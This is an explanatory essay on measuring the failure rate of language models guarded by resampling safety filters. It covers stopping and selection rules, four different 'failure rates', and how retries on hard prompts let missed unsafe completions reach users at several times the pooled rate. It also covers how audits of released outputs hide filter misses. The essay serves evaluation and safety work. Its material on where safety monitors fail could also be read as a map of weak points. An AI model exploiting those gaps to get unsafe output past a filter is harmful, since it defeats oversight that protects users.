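# How stopping and selection rules affect the measured failure rate of a filtered language model

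## Filters that resample: how they work and what can fail

A filtered language model consists of a generator and a filter. The generator is a language model that writes a text, called a completion, in reply to a prompt. The filter, usually a second model trained as a safety classifier, checks each completion before any user sees it. Ball and Haupt (2026) point out in *Don't Walk the Line* that many deployed systems show a refusal in place of a rejected completion. Other systems resample, which means that the generator writes another completion, or several at once, and the system releases one that the filter approves.

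Resampling needs a stopping rule, which determines when the system stops generating, and a selection rule, which determines which completion the user gets if several are approved. Engineers mostly choose these rules for speed and cost, but the rules can also affect how often unsafe text reaches a user and how accurately anyone can measure that rate.

### Why one prompt yields many completions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the ones after it, so two runs on the same prompt can share an opening sentence and then diverge, with one refusing and the other giving instructions. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable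 token (greedy decoding). At higher settings, less likely tokens come up more often.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four open models, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts were judged to be refused in some runs and partly or fully answered in others. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% of the prompts got mixed verdicts, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the model that judged the answers.

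Rare failures take far more draws to appear. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model produced something harmful for 1.6% of the requests when it gave one greedy answer to each, and for 74.0% at least once when it gave 10,000 random samples for each.

Prompts also differ widely. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found the same verdict in all twenty runs for 68% of the prompts, and none of the fifteen prompts about self-harm was unstable. But the model complied with requests for copyrighted text in 45.9% of runs, and nearly nine in ten of those prompts were unstable. An average over all prompts hides this spread. A hard prompt is one for which a large share of completions are unsafe, and hard prompts matter a great deal once a system resamples.

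### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The filter gives each completion a risk score, typically between 0 and 1, and approves the completion if the score is below a threshold. Ball and Haupt use a threshold of 0.5 for Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. An approved completion may still be unsafe, because approval means only that its score was below the threshold.

A filter can fail by approving an unsafe completion or rejecting a safe one. Its miss rate is the share of unsafe completions it approves. Lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate but makes the filter reject more safe completions, and no threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate safe completions from unsafe ones. Ball and Haupt argue that these failures concentrate near the threshold, where a small error in the score flips the decision.

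*WAtcher* (2026) reports measurements of both errors for a robot whose filter checks each short stretch of movement before the robot carries it out. In a replay, the filter rejected 146 of 178 hazardous proposals, so its miss rate was 18%. It also rejected 520 of 9,758 safe proposals, or 5.3%. Only 0.35% of the proposals it accepted were hazardous. This is far lower than the miss rate mainly because hazardous proposals made up less than 2% of the total.

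### Three ways to resample

Suppose the generator, given some prompt, would produce the six completions below in this order, and the filter's threshold is 0.5.

| Completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Filter's decision | reject | reject | approve | approve | reject | approve |

The simplest procedure makes one attempt at a time. The system generates, scores and rejects completion 1, then completion 2. Completion 3 scores 0.42, so the system releases it and stops, without generating completions 4 to 6. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) call this the sequential protocol in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. Daniel Ziegler described the same loop to Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, for a project that kept injuries out of machine-written stories. The system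 never has to choose between approved completions, because it stops at the first one. It needs a retry cap, a maximum number of attempts after which it returns nothing or a fallback. Without a cap, the loop could run for a very long time on a prompt whose completions the filter nearly always rejects.

Drawing one completion at a time wastes none, but the user waits through every rejection. The second procedure draws full batches until one contains an approval. With batches of four, the system generates completions 1 to 4 together, scores them all, and finds two approvals, so it stops after the first batch. If the filter had rejected all four, the system would have drawn four more. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, explain that a server with spare capacity can generate the whole batch in parallel, so the user waits once for four attempts, though the batch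 finishes only when its longest completion does. Their method stops after at most two batches because they expect further rounds to add too much waiting time.

When a batch contains several approved completions, the selection rule determines which one the system releases. Releasing the first approved completion in the batch gives number 3, as before. Releasing the one with the safest score gives number 4, and picking at random can give either.

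The third procedure, best-of-n, generates a fixed number of completions and releases the one with the best score. With n equal to six, the system generates all six completions and releases number 6, which has the lowest risk score. Jacobson and colleagues define "best" by a reward model, which rates quality, so in their version the system releases the completion with the highest score. Plain best-of-n has no threshold, so it releases a completion even if all n look dangerous. Some systems add a threshold. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies pipelines that first drop the completions a safety model rejects and then return the remaining one with the highest reward. If the safety model fails to reject an unsafe completion, that completion can still have the highest reward and be released. The benefit of picking the completion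 with the safest score likewise depends on how well the scores rank the completions that remain.

So the same generator, the same filter and the same six draws can put three different texts in front of the user.

Designs in current research mix these procedures. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) introduced value-filtered decoding, which applies the filter token by token during generation instead of to a finished completion. At each step, the system draws a batch of candidates for the next token. For each candidate, a classifier estimates the probability that the completed text will be safe if it continues from there. This estimate is called the value, and unlike a risk score, a higher value is safer. The system goes through the candidates in order and takes the first whose value reaches the threshold. If none does, it takes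 the candidate with the highest value.

Einbinder and colleagues used batches of 40 candidate tokens in their experiments. To save computation, the system drew one token first and generated the other 39 only if the filter rejected it. It then took the first token the filter approved, or used best-of-n if the filter rejected all 40. On one test set, this method raised the share of responses that a judge model labelled safe from 84% to 93.5%.

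The fallback matters because a token chosen that way has failed the filter. The fallback rate stayed below 10% in most settings, but was about 70% on one dataset with the strictest threshold tested. The method also filters each token individually, so calculations for whole completions do not carry over to it without further work.

### Quantities, estimators and bias

The quantity to be estimated is a fact about the system, such as that 2% of its completions for a certain prompt are unsafe. An estimator is a method of guessing that quantity from a sample, such as generating 50 completions, having somebody label them, and dividing the number labelled unsafe by 50. Bias is the estimator's average value over many repeated samples minus the true quantity. If the labeller overlooks one unsafe completion in ten, this estimator gives 1.8% on average, so its bias is minus 0.2 percentage points.

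An unbiased estimator can still be far off in a single run. If the true rate is 2% and the labels are perfect, a sample of 50 completions contains no unsafe ones about 36% of the time, and the evaluator then reports a rate of zero. Collecting more completions reduces this sampling error but doesn't reduce bias from labelling errors.

An unrepresentative sample can still give a sound estimate if the estimator accounts for how the sample was produced. To study harmful outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling, Angell and colleagues draw completions from a version of the model that they have made less safe. The raw share of harmful completions in this sample would badly overstate the original model's rate, so they weight each completion by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is unbiased, and on their benchmarks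 it matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A stopping rule also affects which completions end up in a sample, so the estimator should account for that too.

Evaluators must also say which quantity they are estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and need different calculations, yet evaluators often report a single figure without saying which it is. The term "failure rate" is at least as ambiguous for a system that generates several completions and shows one.

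### A running example

In this example, a system receives two kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts make up 90% of the traffic, and 2% of their completions are unsafe. Hard prompts make up the other 10%, and 80% of their completions are unsafe. On both kinds, the filter approves 1% of unsafe completions (its miss rate) and rejects 10% of safe ones.

The approval rate is the share of completions for a given prompt that the filter approves, rightly or wrongly. Mukherjee and colleagues give the general formula, which adds the safe completions that get through to the unsafe ones that get through. If u is the unsafe share for a prompt, then in this example

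approval rate = 0.90 × (1 − u) + 0.01 × u.

For an ordinary prompt that comes to 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.8822, or 88.2%. For a hard prompt it is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.188, or 18.8%. The same sums in whole numbers, for 10,000 completions of each kind:

| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| Safe and approved | 8,820 | 1,800 |
| Unsafe completions | 200 | 8,000 |
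| Unsafe and approved | 2 | 80 |
| All approved | 8,822 | 1,880 |
| Approval rate | 88.2% | 18.8% |

The filter is equally accurate on both kinds of prompt. The approval rates differ only because the generator's outputs differ so much between them. Mukherjee and colleagues also show that a system making one attempt at a time, with no retry cap, needs an average of 1 divided by the approval rate attempts, which is about 1.13 for an ordinary prompt and 5.32 for a hard one. If the system draws batches of four, the first batch almost always contains an approved output on an ordinary prompt, but contains none about 43% of the time on a hard prompt.

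The example makes two simplifying assumptions. First, it treats completions for one prompt as independent draws, so a rejection does not change the odds on the next attempt. This is reasonable for a language model that starts afresh each time, but less so for a system that continues from where it failed. The robot in *WAtcher* often proposed a similar movement again after a rejection, and its 178 hazardous proposals came from only 105 trials. Second, the example gives the filter the same error rates on every prompt, whereas real filters probably do worse on hard ones. When Ball and Haupt scored one small model's answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's safety training, 20% of the scores fell in the uncertain range between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 1% for harmless prompts.

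Suppose the operator of this system changes a rule, for example from releasing the first approved completion to drawing batches of four and releasing the approved one with the safest score. The share of unsafe texts among those that users see might rise, fall or stay the same. An evaluator's estimate of that share might also change, even if the share itself does not. The two questions are therefore whether the new rule changes the system's true failure rate and whether it distorts the estimate of that rate.

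## Four rates that are called the failure rate

Whether a new rule changes the failure rate depends on how the failure rate is defined. For the system in the running example, an evaluator could correctly report 9.8%, 1%, 0.12% or 0.45%, depending on which unsafe texts they count and which total they divide by.

Suppose the evaluator takes 100,000 prompts from the system's traffic and generates one completion for each. The shares in the running example then give these counts:

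| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Unsafe | 1,800 | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Unsafe and approved | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| All approved | 79,398 | 1,880 | 81,278 |

The raw unsafe rate is the share of all generated completions that are unsafe, before any filtering. Here it is 9,800 / 100,000 = 9.8%.

The miss rate is the share of unsafe completions that the filter approves, which is 98 / 9,800 = 1%. The calculation uses only unsafe completions, so a filter can have the same miss rate whether unsafe text is common or rare.

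The pooled unsafe share is the fraction of all approved completions that are unsafe, regardless of which prompt they came from. It is 98 / 81,278 = 0.12%.

The released failure rate is the share of released outputs that are unsafe, with each answered prompt counted once. Suppose the system retries every prompt until the filter approves something. The output is then a random draw from the completions the filter would approve for that prompt. On ordinary prompts 18 in 79,398 of those are unsafe, or 0.0227%. On hard prompts it is 80 in 1,880, or 4.26%. Every prompt ends with one released output, so the two figures count in proportion to traffic:

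0.90 × 0.0227% + 0.10 × 4.26% = 0.446%, or about 0.45%.

Out of 100,000 prompts, about 446 get an unsafe answer, and 426 of those are hard prompts.

### Why the released rate is 3.7 times the pooled share

Hard prompts make up 10% of the traffic but only 2.3% of the pool (1,880 of 81,278), because the filter rejects most of what the generator writes for them. Retrying brings their share back to 10%, a 4.3-fold increase, and reduces the share of ordinary prompts by 8%. Hard prompts account for 80 of the 98 unsafe texts in the pool, so the overall rate rises 3.7-fold.

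Calculating the rate for a single hard prompt gives the same result. Each attempt has a 0.8% chance of producing an unsafe completion that the filter approves. The system makes 5.32 attempts on average, so the rate is 5.32 × 0.8%, or 4.26%. Daniel Ziegler made much the same point to Filan, that the classifier has more chances to make a mistake on a prompt that needs many draws.

The pool here contains the same number of completions for every prompt, counting both approved and rejected ones. If an operator instead collects the approved completions from a system that retries until approval, there is one per prompt, and 0.45% of them are unsafe. Two files of "approved completions" from the same generator and filter can therefore differ almost fourfold in their unsafe share, and a reader could not tell why from the texts alone.

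Ziegler's team had paid for labels on 100,033 unfiltered story continuations before it realised, he told Filan, that the obvious calculation did not estimate the failure rate of the whole system. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* by weighting each prompt by 1 divided by its approval rate. With their baseline filter, the raw unsafe rate was 2.4%, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 unsafe continuations (0.08%), and the estimated released failure rate was 3.0 per 100,000. The published counts imply a pooled share of about 2.8 per 100,000.

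That gap is far smaller than in the running example. For the team's final filter, the gap is reversed, and the corrected estimate of 2.2 per 100,000 is lower than the pooled share of about 2.7. Each of these filters missed just two unsafe continuations, so chance could easily explain both gaps. Still, the correction evidently doesn't always raise the estimate.

### When the two rates agree, and when the sign reverses

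Let a be the approval rate for a prompt and f the unsafe share among its approved completions. Pooling weights each prompt's f by its a, so the pooled share is the average of a × f divided by the average of a. The released failure rate, with retries until approval, is the plain average of f. Subtracting one from the other gives

pooled share − released failure rate = covariance of a and f / average of a.

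The covariance is negative when prompts with low approval rates tend to have a higher unsafe share among their approved completions. Pooling then understates the released rate. In the running example, dividing the covariance of −0.00264 by the average approval rate of 0.813 gives a gap of −0.33 percentage points, so the pooled rate is 0.12% when the released rate is 0.45%.

Ziegler and colleagues warn of a narrower case, in which pooling gives too low a figure because the filter misses a larger share of the unsafe completions on prompts that produce more of them. Pooling can be wrong even when the filter misses the same share on every prompt. In the running example, the filter misses 1% of unsafe completions on both kinds of prompt, and the pooled figure is still wrong by a factor of 3.7 because a hard prompt has few safe completions to dilute the misses.

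The two rates agree when a and f are unrelated across prompts. For example, the hard prompts could be replaced with prompts whose completions are 2% unsafe, like those of the ordinary prompts. If a separate formatting check then rejected half of the new prompts' completions that pass the filter, safe and unsafe alike, the approval rate for these prompts would fall to 44.1%, but the unsafe share of their approved completions would still be 0.0227%. Pooling would give these prompts too little weight, but this wouldn't change the result because both groups have the same f. The rates also agree if every prompt has the same approval rate, however much f varies.

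Pooling instead overstates the released failure rate when the filter is overcautious about harmless prompts. Suppose half the prompts are ordinary and half are questions about medicines. Every completion for the medical prompts is safe, but the filter rejects 80% of them because of their vocabulary. For every 100,000 prompts with one completion each, the filter approves 44,110 completions on the ordinary prompts, 10 of them unsafe, and 10,000 on the medical ones. The pooled share of unsafe completions is 10 / 54,110 = 0.0185%. With retrying, medical prompts account for half of the released outputs, so the released failure rate is half of 0.0227%, or 0.0113%. The pooled share overstates this rate by 63%.

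A real service probably has prompts of both sorts, so nobody can tell the direction or size of the error without knowing how approval rates vary across prompts.

Statisticians met this problem long before language models, in data with groups of unequal size. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of a toxicology experiment on pregnant animals. The mothers most sensitive to a poison may lose more foetuses and also bear a higher proportion of pups with defects. Small litters then have the highest defect rates, and the rate over all pups understates the rate in a typical litter. A hard prompt is like a small litter, because few of its completions survive and a higher proportion of the survivors are bad. Statisticians call this informative cluster size, which means that the expected outcome for a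 random member of a group depends on the group's size.

Averaging over members can be a valid choice. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) construct a fictional trial in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if each person counts equally and 3 if each cluster does. Each is the correct answer to a different question, and Kahan and colleagues warn that a researcher who picks an analysis for technical reasons may answer the wrong one. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for such trials, treats the weighting as part of the definition of what a trial measures, and allows other weights, such as equal weight for each month. Similarly, an operator might want to weight users equally if a few of them send most of the hard prompts.

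An evaluator can get the released rate by computing the unsafe share for each prompt and then averaging over prompts, but only if the test includes enough completions per prompt. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* points out that groups with no observed members do not count in either kind of average, and a prompt is such a group if the filter rejects all its completions. With one completion per prompt, 81% of the hard prompts drop out and the average is again 0.12%. With ten completions per prompt, about 12% of the hard prompts still drop out.

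### Who needs which rate

People training the generator need the raw unsafe rate because it measures the model on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the complement of such a rate, the share of responses that comply with the company's safety policies. OpenAI ran these tests without its products' safeguards, on conversations chosen because its existing models handled them badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the running example, the comparable figure is the 80% for hard prompts, not the 9.8% for all prompts. The card also gives scores for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on, so its safety scores describe different stages of the system.

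The filter's developer cares most about the miss rate and the share of safe text that the filter rejects. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured both for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On the English test cases, the service missed 11.4% of the harmful texts and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. The cases were synthetic user messages and conversations, about half of them harmful.

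Calculating a released failure rate, or even a pooled share, from these error rates requires knowing how common harmful messages are. If half of all messages are harmful, as in the test, about 10% of the messages the service does not flag are harmful. If 5% of all messages are harmful, that share is about 0.6%.

A filter's miss rate also depends on the mix of unsafe texts it is tested on. Across all the languages tested, Tuteliq Detect missed 4.9% of messages from perpetrators but 36.4% of reports by third parties. Tuzhykov sent those reports without the settings the service offers for them. The filter also missed 9 of 28 harmful texts from a language model that had written none of the main test set. That sample is small, but the result gives developers a reason to measure the miss rate again when the generator changes.

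The pooled share suits uses that treat approved completions as interchangeable. For example, if a team filters a million completions and trains another model on those that pass, every approved completion counts equally, whichever prompt it came from. The pooled share is also the released failure rate of a system with a retry cap of one, which generates one completion per prompt and shows a refusal if the filter rejects it.

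A company that deploys a system with retries needs the released failure rate, because it determines how many unsafe texts reach users. Over a million answered prompts, a rate of 0.45% means about 4,460 unsafe texts. A company that planned using the pooled share would expect about 1,200.

The released failure rate is also defined per answered prompt, so blocked prompts are left out of the total. For the one-attempt system in the running example, including them would lower the rate from 0.12% to 0.098%. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models as robot controllers in scenes with a hidden hazard and counted unsafe actions per hazardous episode. The rate was 14% when the models answered in chat and 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. If a provider's safety filter blocked an answer, the episode was counted as a refusal and kept in the total. That is sensible for measuring how often a request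 leads to harm, but the result is not a released failure rate as defined here.

Even the released failure rate is an average over many people's prompts, so an individual user's rate can differ from it. A user who sends only ordinary prompts gets an unsafe answer about once in 4,400 times, while a user who sends only hard prompts gets one about once in 23.

### What an audit of released outputs leaves out

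An operator can estimate the released failure rate directly by having people label a random sample of released outputs. These labels aren't enough to estimate the raw unsafe rate or the miss rate, because both depend on the unsafe completions that the filter rejected, which the labelers never see.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and used bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the data on who absconds depend on the decisions being evaluated. Lending has the same structure. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

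More auditing of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the operator audits every released output and also keeps a log of how many attempts each prompt took. For hard prompts this establishes that 0.8% of attempts end in an unsafe release and 18% in a safe one. At least two quite different systems fit those facts:

| Hard prompts | Running example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of completions | 80% | 20% |
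| Unsafe completions approved | 1% | 4% |
| Safe completions rejected | 10% | 77.5% |
| Attempts ending in an unsafe release | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Attempts ending in a safe release | 18% | 18% |

In the alternative case, the generator is much safer and the filter much worse. The raw unsafe rate over all traffic would be 3.8% instead of 9.8%, and the overall miss rate would be 2.6% instead of 1%. Both cases would produce the same logs. Each kind of prompt has three unknowns and only two measured quantities, so no amount of data from released outputs can distinguish the two cases.

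Such data still put bounds on the rates. If the operator keeps only the first completion for each of the 100,000 prompts and labels only those the filter approved, the 18,722 rejected completions have no label. They could all be safe or all be unsafe, so the raw unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 18.8%, and the miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. These ranges are too wide to be much use.

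The gap in the data also limits comparisons between filters. An audit of released outputs can show how many unsafe texts a stricter filter would have stopped, but not how many a more lenient one would let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from working for a microlending company that wanted to test an algorithm against its loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the algorithm was right to reject loans the officers had approved, but there were no records for loans the officers had refused.

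According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), exact estimates require that labeling depend only on recorded information and that every kind of case have some chance of being labeled. Judges often break the first requirement because they notice things in court that nobody writes down. Filters have an advantage over judges and loan officers here, because a filter decides by a score that the software can log. But a filter breaks the second requirement completely, since a completion that scores above the threshold has no chance of release. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this mechanism with a model whose own threshold determines which outcomes anyone observes. It describes learning from the accepted cases alone as the naive approach, and a developer who retrains a filter only on released outputs is taking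 that approach.

The remedy is to label some of the rejected completions. Medical researchers have worked on this method for decades because doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose first test was positive, which causes what is called verification bias. For instance, a surgeon can biopsy the hotspots on a scan for cancer that has spread, but a clear scan shows no site to biopsy. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that incomplete checking of this kind always biases a test's sensitivity, which for a filter is 1 minus the miss rate. If the test result alone determines who gets checked, it does not bias the predictive values, which for a filter include the unsafe share of approved completions.

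Moderators who review only the texts a filter blocked will underestimate its miss rate, because none of those texts are misses. If auditors review only the texts it released, they will overestimate the rate. Every unsafe text they find is a miss, so the miss rate calculated from their sample is 100%.

De Groot and colleagues describe a correction by Begg and Greenes that is easy to apply to a filtered model. The evaluator labels random samples of the approved and rejected completions, then scales each result up to the full size of its group. In the running example, 51.8% of the 18,722 rejected completions are unsafe, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 259 unsafe ones, which scales up to roughly 9,700. Adding the 98 unsafe completions among the approved ones gives a total of about 9,800, from which the evaluator can calculate both the raw unsafe rate of 9.8% and the miss rate of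 1%.

The 500 extra labels are the easy part because unsafe text is common among rejected completions but rare among approved ones. This calculation assumed labels for all 81,278 approved completions. A sample of 1,000 would contain 1.2 unsafe completions on average, and about 30% of the time it would contain none, which would make the estimated miss rate zero. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that the standard corrections break down when there are few false negatives.

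## Releasing the first approved completion

The released failure rate is 0.45% for a system that makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first approval. The rate stays the same if the system writes completions in batches of four, provided that it keeps going until one is approved and its choice does not depend on what the completions contain. This holds even though the system then writes more completions per prompt and often has several approved ones to choose from.

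### Why batch size makes no difference

For a single prompt, let a be the approval rate and b the chance that one attempt produces an unsafe completion that the filter approves. For a hard prompt in the running example, a is 18.8% and b is 0.8%. Assume that the attempts are independent and that the generator, filter and threshold stay the same.

To release an unsafe completion at attempt k, the system must reject k − 1 completions and then approve an unsafe one. The probability of this is (1 − a)^(k−1) × b. The probability that it releases anything at all at attempt k is (1 − a)^(k−1) × a. Dividing the first by the second gives

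probability that a completion released at attempt k is unsafe = b / a.

The number of earlier attempts cancels out of the division, so on a hard prompt the failure rate of the released completion is 4.26% whether it came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. The number also cancels out for any other property of the text, such as its length or topic, so the released text has the same distribution whichever attempt produced it.

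Now suppose the system draws batches and releases the first approved completion in the first batch that has one. A system working one attempt at a time would release the same text from the same sequence of draws. The only difference is that the batch system generates a few more completions and throws them away.

The result above also holds for a random pick among a batch's approved completions. If the batch is randomly shuffled before filtering, its completions are still independent draws from the same distribution, so the result applies to the first approved completion in the shuffled order. That completion is a random pick among the approved ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this in much the same way, by giving each candidate a random arrival time and taking the first accepted arrival.

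We can check the case of a batch of two on a hard prompt by hand. The chance that the filter approves exactly one completion, and that it is unsafe, is 2 × 0.008 × 0.812 = 1.30%. The chance that it approves both and the random pick is unsafe is 0.188 × 0.008 = 0.15%. Together, these give a 1.45% chance of releasing an unsafe completion. The filter approves at least one completion in 34.07% of batches, so the failure rate among released completions is again 1.45 / 34.07 = 4.26%.

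Stopping early therefore saves computation without reducing safety. Iyengar simulated a system that solves programming problems and uses tests as its filter. Each problem had a budget of 256 units, where one unit is the computation needed for one sample from a small model. The system solved 15.3% of problems when it used the full budget and 15.2% when it stopped at the first accepted solution, which used three quarters of the budget. The simulation drew its attempts independently, so it confirms the algebra and the saving but can't show whether a real system's attempts are independent.

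### When the proof does not apply

The proof requires the order of the completions to be independent of their content. A system that generates a batch in parallel can easily violate this requirement. An engineer who doesn't want users to wait for the longest completion may release whichever approved one finishes first, which favours short completions.

The effect on the failure rate depends on whether unsafe completions are shorter or longer than safe ones. Suppose the prompt is hard and the batch size is four. If unsafe completions are always shorter, the system releases an unsafe text whenever the batch contains an approved unsafe completion, and the failure rate rises from 4.26% to 5.6%. If they are always longer, it falls to 3.1%. With batches of 16, the two rates are 12.5% and 0.6%, so batch size matters a great deal under this rule.

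Refusals tend to be shorter than instructions, so releasing the first completion to finish may well lower the failure rate in practice, but there seems to be little direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from problems with right and wrong answers. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found that on problem sets that the models mostly failed, correct solutions averaged about 300 to 450 characters and incorrect ones about 440 to 650, so releasing the first to finish would have favoured correct solutions.

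Some systems tell the generator that the filter rejected its last completion, or show it the rejected text and ask for a better one. This feedback makes the attempts dependent, so, as Bae points out, the model of independent attempts does not cover them. The model does cover a self-contained routine in which the generator drafts and then revises, if the whole routine counts as one attempt.

With feedback, the second attempt has its own unsafe share and miss rate. Suppose that on a hard prompt the feedback cuts the unsafe share from 80% to 40%, and the filter still misses 1% of unsafe completions. Then only 0.7% of approved second attempts are unsafe. If the generator instead rewords the same harmful content, and the unsafe share stays at 80% while the miss rate rises to 5%, then 18% of approved second attempts are unsafe. An evaluator cannot tell from first-attempt data which of these will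 happen.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, guarded against a similar problem when they made training data for mathematics. They showed a model its failed solution along with the correct answer and asked for a new derivation. A model that knows the answer can invent steps that lead to it, so they removed the final answer from the new solution and kept the solution only if the model could reach the same answer from the remaining steps.

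### Why later approvals are riskier across many prompts

The tenth attempt at any one prompt is as safe as the first, but across a service's whole traffic, tenth attempts are less safe on average because the prompts that reach a tenth attempt are mostly hard ones. The table shows results for 100,000 prompts from the running example, each retried until a completion is approved.

| Attempt | Prompts still unanswered | Hard prompts among them | Approved | Approved but unsafe | Unsafe share of approved |
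|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 81,278 | 98 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 18,722 | 43% | 10,880 | 67 | 0.62% |
| 3 | 7,842 | 84% | 2,341 | 53 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 5,501 | 97% | 1,136 | 43 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 4,365 | 99.6% | 833 | 35 | 4.2% |
| 6 or later | 3,532 | 99.9% | 3,532 | 150 | 4.3% |

The unsafe share of approved completions rises with each attempt because the prompts that reach later attempts are more often hard, not because the filter gets worse. The filter rejects 81.2% of completions on hard prompts and 11.8% on ordinary ones, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is hard by 6.9. Those odds start at 1 to 9, rise to roughly 3 to 4 after one rejection, and reach 36 to 1 after three. The unsafe share then levels off at 4.26%, the rate for hard prompts alone.

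The first attempt produces 81% of all answers but only about a fifth of the unsafe ones. An evaluator who tests the system with one completion per prompt would miss all the unsafe answers that come from later attempts.

### Experiments with tests as the filter

Most measurements of this effect come from programming and mathematics, where the filter is a set of tests or an answer check. A wrong solution that passes corresponds to an unsafe completion that the filter approves.

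Resampling can get strong results from a weak model when correct answers can be reliably identified. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran an open model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of the bugs, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct sample from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the best result from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because neither method could reliably pick out the rare correct answers.

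In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests are imperfect. They used two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered solutions with the original tests and checked correctness with much larger test suites that the filter did not use. For each model, they had at least 200 solutions per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise.

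Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often if they came from a weaker model. More attempts cannot fix this, because on any given exercise a passing solution is equally likely to be wrong whichever attempt produced it. This limits accuracy so much that several of the weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time.

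To find the best number of attempts, K, Stroebl and colleagues then shuffled each exercise's 200 solutions 1,000 times and took the first that passed within K attempts. A correct solution scored 1, no solution scored 0, and a wrong solution that passed scored minus the penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best K was five or fewer for all four models, even when computing was treated as free. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero.

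The share of released solutions that were wrong rose with K. Stroebl and colleagues call this surprising at first, since each sample is independent of the earlier ones. They attribute it to a split between exercises that a model nearly always solves and exercises it nearly always fails. The easy ones drop out within a few attempts, leaving mostly the hard ones. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

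Their appendix models easy and hard tasks, much like the running example. For Llama 3.1 8B, they set the share of easy tasks at 58%. The model solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones on any attempt, and the tests pass 25% of wrong solutions. Their formulas imply that 16% of the solutions accepted at the first attempt are wrong, 42% at the second and 58% at the third, and the share approaches 63% with further attempts. The curve has the same shape as the running example's but is far higher, mainly because the tests have a miss rate of 25%, compared with 1% for the safety filter.

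Iyengar repeated the comparison between models in 2026 and found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These figures appear to conflict with those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two studies use different denominators. Iyengar divides the wrong solutions that pass by all wrong solutions, which gives a miss rate, whereas Stroebl and colleagues divide them by all passing solutions. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that they are a small share of what passes. Similarly, upgrading the generator could raise a safety filter's miss rate and still lower the released failure rate.

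Rao and colleagues directly measured how the risk varied with the number of attempts. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and the filter checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get one solution that passed and one that failed. Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from.

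| Attempts needed | Passing solutions judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

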